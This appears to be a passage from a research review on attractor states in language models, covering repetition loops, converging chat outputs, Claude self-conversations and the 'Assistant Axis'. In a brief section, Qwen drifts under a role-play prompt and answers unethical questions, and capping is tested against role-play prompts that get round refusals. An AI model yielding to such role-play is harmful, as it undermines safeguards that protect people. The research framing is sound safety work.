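One recent study applies the mathematics of attractors directly to repetition in a different kind of model, the continuous diffusion language model. Such a model starts with random numbers at every position in a text, removes the noise over many steps (usually 64 in this study), and converts the numbers into words only at the end. With self-conditioning, the model predicts the finished text at each step and receives that prediction as an extra input at the next step.

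In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this feedback causes repetition. On average, 7.28% of the four-word sequences in a text from their main model, ELF-B, had already occurred in that text. The share was below 1.92% in 95% of the BBC articles they checked. Weakening the feedback reduced repetition, and a model trained without self-conditioning had almost none.

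To study the loop, they averaged the prediction over all positions in the text, which gives a single list of numbers u. They stopped the process 85% of the way through, held the noisy text and the step fixed, and applied the resulting map u → g(u) 200 times. They tracked the relative residual

‖g(u) − u‖ / ‖u‖

which is zero at a fixed point. On average it fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009, so the frozen map does settle very close to a fixed point.

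The real process has far fewer steps in which to settle. If the residual shrank at a steady rate, each application of the map removed about 3.5% of it, so the ten or so steps that remain of the 64 at that stage would remove about 30%. The fixed point also moves, because the noisy text changes at every step. Each frozen map was run from only one starting point, so the experiment doesn't show whether different starting points lead to the same place or how large the basin is.

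Zhang and colleagues then examined how the loop responds to small changes near the fixed point. They use the rule

next deviation = J × (current deviation) + f

where J, the Jacobian, is the equivalent of a slope in many dimensions and f stands for the rest of the denoising process. In some directions, called modes, J only multiplies a deviation by a number, the gain μ. They found that the largest gain was below 1, so deviations shrink in every direction if f is zero. If f is constant, the deviation along a mode settles at f/(1 − μ). With f = 0.1, that is 0.2 for a gain of 0.5 but 1.0 for a gain of 0.9. The mode with the largest gain can therefore accumulate much more of a steady push than the others.

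One such mode became dominant as denoising progressed. The ratio of the largest gain to the second largest rose from 1.00 when denoising was 40% complete to 3.04 at 80%, while repetition in the intermediate predictions rose from 3.2% to 11.6%. Texts whose feedback extended further along the dominant mode were more repetitive. The analysis assumes that J is symmetric and that f does not depend on u. Zhang and colleagues present it as a local approximation that does not account for the whole process.

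For steering, they used a difference of means between the feedback in the most repetitive quarter of 4,096 texts and the feedback in the least repetitive quarter. They subtracted this direction from the feedback at every step. In one run over several strengths, the results were:

| Steering strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated four-word sequences | 7.22% | 5.64% | 4.52% | 3.11% | 1.85% | 1.58% |
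| Grammar score | 79.8 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| Similarity to human-written texts | 22.2 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 11.7 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

At the chosen strength of 0.5, steering reduced repetition from 7.28% to 4.48% over five runs. But 74% of the texts still repeated more than the BBC threshold, compared with 90% before steering. With stronger steering, the texts were grammatical but, as a collection, looked less and less like human writing.

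The steering direction is about 55° to 65° from the dominant mode, so its success supports the theory only indirectly. More direct evidence is that steering along the measured mode itself also reduced repetition, while steering along random directions did not do so reliably.

Repetition falls gradually as steering strength increases, with no obvious threshold. The linear rule predicts this because it has a single fixed point that moves in proportion to the steering strength. However, these results are averages over about a thousand texts and could hide sudden changes in individual ones.

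Another of their experiments comes close to testing whether repetition persists on its own. When they cut off the feedback halfway through the process, only 0.66% of the four-word sequences in the finished texts were repeats, although intermediate predictions at that stage normally contain about 7.5%. Cutting it off after three quarters of the process left 4.89%. Repetition apparently fades without continued feedback. However, the grammar score also fell to 56 with the earlier cut, so some of the repetition may have disappeared because the text became garbled.

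These results don't automatically apply to models that write one token at a time. A diffusion model feeds back a fixed-length list of numbers, so researchers can freeze everything else, apply the same map repeatedly and measure its slopes. A token-by-token model feeds back a word, and a small change in its activations either switches that word or leaves it the same, so the loop through the text has no ordinary slope. The text also gets longer with every token. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that repetition builds up along the text in token-by-token models, whereas in diffusion models it forms before there are any words. Even if a token-by-token model falls into stable loops, there may be no single dominant direction behind them.

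### What keeps a loop going

Persistent loops are easy to demonstrate in models that generate text one token at a time. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models prompts designed to cause loops and had them always choose the most likely token. On one of the two tasks, every run was still looping near the 2,500-token limit, even though no steering vector was applied.

They argue that some attention heads lock onto the latest stretch of text, and that reusing its stored keys and values stabilises the loop. When their tool, LoopGuard, detects signs of a loop, it deletes the stored keys and values of the repeated stretch. This reduced the share of looping runs on that task from 100% to 1.3% for one model and 1.7% for the other.

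Storing the keys and values is unlikely to cause the loop, because as long as none have been deleted, recomputing them from the same text would give the same numbers and the loop would continue. Deleting them prevents later tokens from attending to the repeated words, so the experiment shows that the loop depends on access to the repeated text, as the feedback account predicts.

The models often began repeating again after the tool intervened, which it did 4.8 times per text on average. This looks like a return to an attractor, but the prompts may have started a new loop each time. One task told the model to draft, correct, expand and repeat. Xu, Wu and colleagues sketch a mathematical argument that the loop is an attractor, but it assumes that small deviations shrink, which is what a return test should establish. A more direct test would be to change one word in an established loop and see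 whether the model resumes the original sentence.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured a gradual rise in the probability of repetition, and always choosing the most likely token can turn that rise into a sudden switch. With random sampling, we would instead expect the chance of escape to fall a little with each repetition, as in the invented example.

Different texts converge to different loops. Since even random tokens become more probable when they repeat, a model may have a possible loop for almost any sentence. In Hopfield's network, the weights determine which patterns are stable, but in a language model stability also depends heavily on the text, because enough repetitions can stabilize a sentence the model would otherwise hardly ever write. Researchers could test for convergence to one particular loop by placing the same repeated sentence after many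 different openings and checking whether the continuations become identical.

One part of this process may start a loop and another may sustain it. If strengthening the feature for "Tom" makes a model write "Tom Tom Tom", the feature caused the first repetitions, but the repeated words may be enough to continue the loop. If the loop continues after the steering stops, the steering was needed only to start it. An experimenter could then delete the repeated words, or leave them in place and suppress the feature, to see which change ends the loop.

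Repetition matters when testing whether the effects of steering persist. Strong steering toward weddings may leave a model repeating the word "wedding" long after the steering has ended, and a score based only on the topic would count this as a lasting effect. Researchers should also measure repetition and check whether the model can still write varied sentences about weddings.

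## Attractors in conversations and in repeated rewriting

A conversation can settle into one subject or tone without repeating any sentences. Researchers also call this an attractor, but here the state is the transcript, and a kind of behaviour recurs, such as flattery or talk about consciousness.

Most studies of such behaviour analyse only the text that models produce, not their activations. They use a separate program to convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then look for clusters. Two different models can write messages with almost identical embeddings even if their activations are very different. A cluster of embeddings is therefore evidence that the messages have similar meanings, but not that there is a basin in activation space.

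### Four descriptions of Grace Hopper

Chat models often give much the same answer to the same prompt. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) collected 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" (Hopper was a pioneer of programming languages) from each of two versions of Llama 2 7B. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the chat version was also trained on human ratings of its answers. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the base version's texts were spread out, while the chat version's fell into four groups, each with its own way of describing Hopper.

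Mohammadi then gave the chat version one of its usual openings, changed to end with "She was not". The next few words had unusually low probabilities, but the model soon returned to one of its familiar descriptions, which Mohammadi compares to an attractor state.

This comparison rests on examples, so it isn't clear how often the model returns or whether the base version would do the same. "She was not" is also a weak push away from praise, because adding "only" makes it positive again. All 200 continuations began with the same three words, so they can't show whether different openings converge. The gaps between the four groups may be partly an artefact of the mapping method, t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but can distort the distances between groups.

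The chat version's word choices may simply be more predictable. Mohammadi measured the entropy of the five most likely tokens, which is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and about 2.32 bits if all five are equally likely. The average was 0.96 bits for the chat version and 1.48 for the base version. A model with more predictable word choices will write fewer distinct texts, even without attractors. However, Mohammadi reports that the base version showed no similar attractors at low temperatures, which also make its choices more predictable.

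### Two copies of Claude

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety and behaviour. Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other, with instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or nearly empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

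Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it emerged without intentional training. The pattern was nearly universal, but these conversations all started in much the same way, which weakens the evidence for convergence. Anthropic's automated safety tests are more informative because they gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of those conversations reached the same state within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases. If the state is an attractor, the other conversations either started outside its basin or approached it too slowly to reach it within 50 turns.

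When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. The timing would fit a suggestion by the blogger Scott Alexander, which Ko and Geiping (2026) cite in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, that each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies. If every turn strengthened a tendency by 10%, it would nearly double in seven turns and be about 17 times as strong after 30. This growth resembles the early steps of the rule x → tanh(2x).

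Amplification could explain why the copies leave ordinary conversation, but an attractor must also keep them in the new state. One test would be to insert a question about tax law late in the conversation and check whether they return to discussing cosmic unity.

### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates. They paired up seven models and had them argue about 20 topics, from zoos to corporate tax, for 20 turns. One agent supported a position and the other opposed it. In self-play, both agents were copies of the same model, while mixed pairs combined two different models. (An eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in shorter self-play debates.)

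They converted every message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that the remaining differences would mostly reflect the model and its style. A debate's trajectory is the sequence of its messages' embeddings, and its endpoint is the last embedding. In self-play, the trajectories of different models began close together and then separated. They also separated when the agents had neutral roles. Repeats of selected debates ended in similar places.

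Ko and Geiping call each model's set of endpoints an attractor-like basin. As evidence, they take the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then divide it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They interpret any score above 1 as separation, and their scores range from 1.50 to 4.08.

However, this score cannot be below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets already includes the spread of each. Even two identical sets score 2. For example, endpoints at −1 and 1 have a spread of 1, and their squared distances from an identical pair are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Four of the eight models score below 2: Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus. This means that, by average squared distance, Gemini Flash's endpoints are closer to each model's centre than that model's own endpoints are. In a separate test, endpoints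 grouped by model more than by topic, but only weakly (0.066 on a scale where 1 is perfect grouping).

If each model's debates converged on a single point, its debates on different topics should also become more alike. The spread across topics shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but grew by 31% to 159% for the other five models. Ko and Geiping conclude that the basins are broad regions rather than points. They could be right, since an attractor can be a large set, but then it is more important to show that debates return to the region after a disturbance.

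For mixed pairs, they measured how far each model moved toward its partner. Let s_A and s_B be the self-play endpoints of models A and B on one topic, and let m be A's endpoint when it debates B. The pull on A is

(m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

This is 0 if A ends up where it does in self-play and 1 if it moves all the way to B's endpoint. The averages were:

| Model | Pull toward partners | Spread of its self-play endpoints |
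|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Claude Haiku moved the least. In all five of its pairings, the partner moved further toward Haiku than Haiku moved toward the partner, though the difference was not statistically clear for Qwen. An AI judge also found that Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. GPT-4o mini and Qwen instead made their partners more flattering. GPT-4.1 nano appears the most malleable, but this is based on debates with only one partner, GPT-4o mini, from the same company.

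Pull can also arise by chance. Suppose model A is equally likely to end at (0, 5) or (0, −5), regardless of its partner, and model B always ends at (10, 0). Suppose also that A's self-play debate ended at (0, 5). In a mixed debate with B, A's pull is 0 if A ends at (0, 5) again and 0.4 if A ends at (0, −5). The average pull is 0.2, even though B has no influence on A.

This could account for part of the high pull on GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron, whose endpoints are widely spread. Haiku's endpoints are also widely spread, so its low pull is more convincing. Repeating every self-play debate and calculating the "pull" between the two runs would show how much of the pull comes from chance.

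A conversation partner also influences the model at every turn, like a steering vector that stays on. To test for an attractor, one could replace the partner with a copy of the model after ten turns and check whether the model returns to its self-play style.

### How much text it takes to redirect a loop

A single model can also form a loop by repeatedly rewriting its own output. Ko and Geiping describe 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which repeated paraphrasing settled into alternating between two states, much like repeatedly applying the rule x → −tanh(2x). Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to move such a loop to a different state, and whether it stays there.

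Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model reads a text X and writes a new text Y, and an update rule determines what it reads next:

| Update | Next input |
|---|---|
| Append | X followed by Y |
| Replace | Y alone |
| Dialogue | X followed by Y, labelled with its speaker |

The program normally kept only the last 12,000 characters. Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters after every step and clustered the embeddings. At a fixed step in the loop, the program inserted between 5 and 400 tokens. In the main experiment, these tokens came from a late stage of another run. After 30 steps, Kaplanski compared the run's final cluster with that of an undisturbed run from the same start.

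In append loops, half of the runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partner when about 40 tokens were inserted. With more tokens, the rate levelled off near 67%. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model chooses its words at random. The inserted text therefore added at most about 32 percentage points. Unrelated text had no clear effect, with switching rates of 22% to 26%.

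After an insertion of 400 tokens, only 36% of runs left their original cluster at once and were still outside it at the end. About 16% were still in the cluster they had first moved to. The inserted text drops out of the model's input after 10 to 15 steps, so these figures roughly measure whether its effect persists after it is gone.

When the program kept the whole text, more runs stayed outside their original cluster. With about 400 inserted tokens, half of the runs left the cluster and were still outside it at the end, and with 1,500 tokens, 75% to 80% did. But the inserted text stayed in the input throughout, so it kept influencing the runs.

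The share of runs that stayed in the same new cluster also depended on how long the loop ran:

| Inserted tokens | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in the new cluster after 30 steps | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| Still in the new cluster after 80 steps | 53% | 46% | 46% |

Kaplanski attributes about half of the drop at 2,000 tokens to when the new cluster is measured, rather than to a property of the basins. An insertion of 1,500 tokens is roughly 6,000 characters long, which more than fills the 4,000 characters used for the embedding. The "new cluster" is therefore measured on the inserted text, before the model has responded to it.

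Almost any insertion switched a replace loop, but this is weak evidence that the loops were fragile, because the update rule made the inserted text the model's entire next input. When the model could see the inserted text for one step but its own output still became the next input, only 12% to 32% of runs switched.

Dialogue loops switched clusters 62% of the time after only five tokens of unrelated text were inserted. Estimating how much of this the insertion caused requires knowing how often two undisturbed dialogues end in different clusters. The 35% figure for append loops can't be used here, because dialogue loops have a different update rule, which may produce more or less random variation.

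### Why a cluster needs a baseline

Kaplanski used k-means, a clustering program that divides any set of points into as many clusters as the user requests, even if the points are spread evenly. The borders between clusters may therefore have nothing to do with how the model behaves. If a cluster contains a share p of all final states, two independent runs end in different clusters with probability

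1 − (sum of p² over all clusters)

If two clusters contain 80% and 20% of the final states, two final states drawn independently at random have a 32% chance of falling in different clusters. With twelve equal clusters, the chance is 92%. A researcher who sorts the final states into more clusters will therefore usually find more switching, even if nobody disturbs the loop.

Testing whether runs return to a cluster after a disturbance also requires a baseline. If 80% of all runs end in one cluster, a disturbed run would end there 80% of the time even if it kept no trace of its earlier state, and it would look as though it had been drawn back. Mohammadi's experiment has the same problem, since a chat model that almost always describes Hopper in one of four ways will probably use one of them after a disturbance too.

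Kaplanski's figures for lasting change also need to be compared with undisturbed runs, because those sometimes leave a cluster by chance and don't return. Before calling a cluster a basin, we would want to see disturbed runs return to it more often than chance predicts, and return less often once the disturbance passes some threshold. Kaplanski does not claim that the clusters correspond to attractors inside the model.

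### A direction that tracks drift from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied assistant behaviour by measuring activations during conversations, which can show what happens inside a model when its style changes, unlike embeddings. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. They averaged each model's activations for each role, then subtracted the mean over all roles from the average for its normal assistant behaviour. The result, which they call the Assistant Axis, is a difference-of-means direction.

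Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities. When steered strongly, Llama and Gemma often wrote in a mystical, poetic style. This resembles Claude's conversations with itself, but Lu and colleagues did not study Claude or have a model talk to a copy of itself.

They also measured the models' positions along the axis in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about AI consciousness.

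Lu and colleagues tried to predict a model's position from an embedding of the latest user message. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next answer, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The latest message therefore seems to largely determine the model's position, regardless of where the model was before. If each message only shifted the model from its previous position, we would expect messages to predict the movement better than the position. This is weak evidence against persistence, because messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other, so the latest one also contains information about earlier ones.

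One conversation seems to show the opposite. A prompt made Qwen play a broker who sells inside information, which moved it far from the assistant end. As the user asked for practical explanations, Qwen gradually moved back. In half of the samples, it then refused to help with a fake passport, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". But the practical questions may have pushed the model back, since such questions kept models near the assistant end in other conversations. A better test of whether Qwen returns without help would use messages that favour neither role.

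Lu and colleagues also developed a steering method, activation capping, that prevents drift. If v is a unit vector along the axis and τ is the lowest position they allow, an activation h becomes

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, an activation at position 2 moves to 5, and one at position 7 stays where it is. They applied this at every token in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. The best settings they tried reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to get round refusals, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

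The experimenters add the cap, so it can keep a model near the assistant end even if the model has no attractor there. The Assistant Axis is a useful measure of drift, but these experiments don't show that the model returns to its assistant behaviour by itself. One could test this by capping the activations for the first half of an emotional conversation, then removing the cap and recomputing the stored values from the transcript before continuing. If the model then drifted as far as one that was never capped, neither the cap nor the text written under it would have had a lasting effect.
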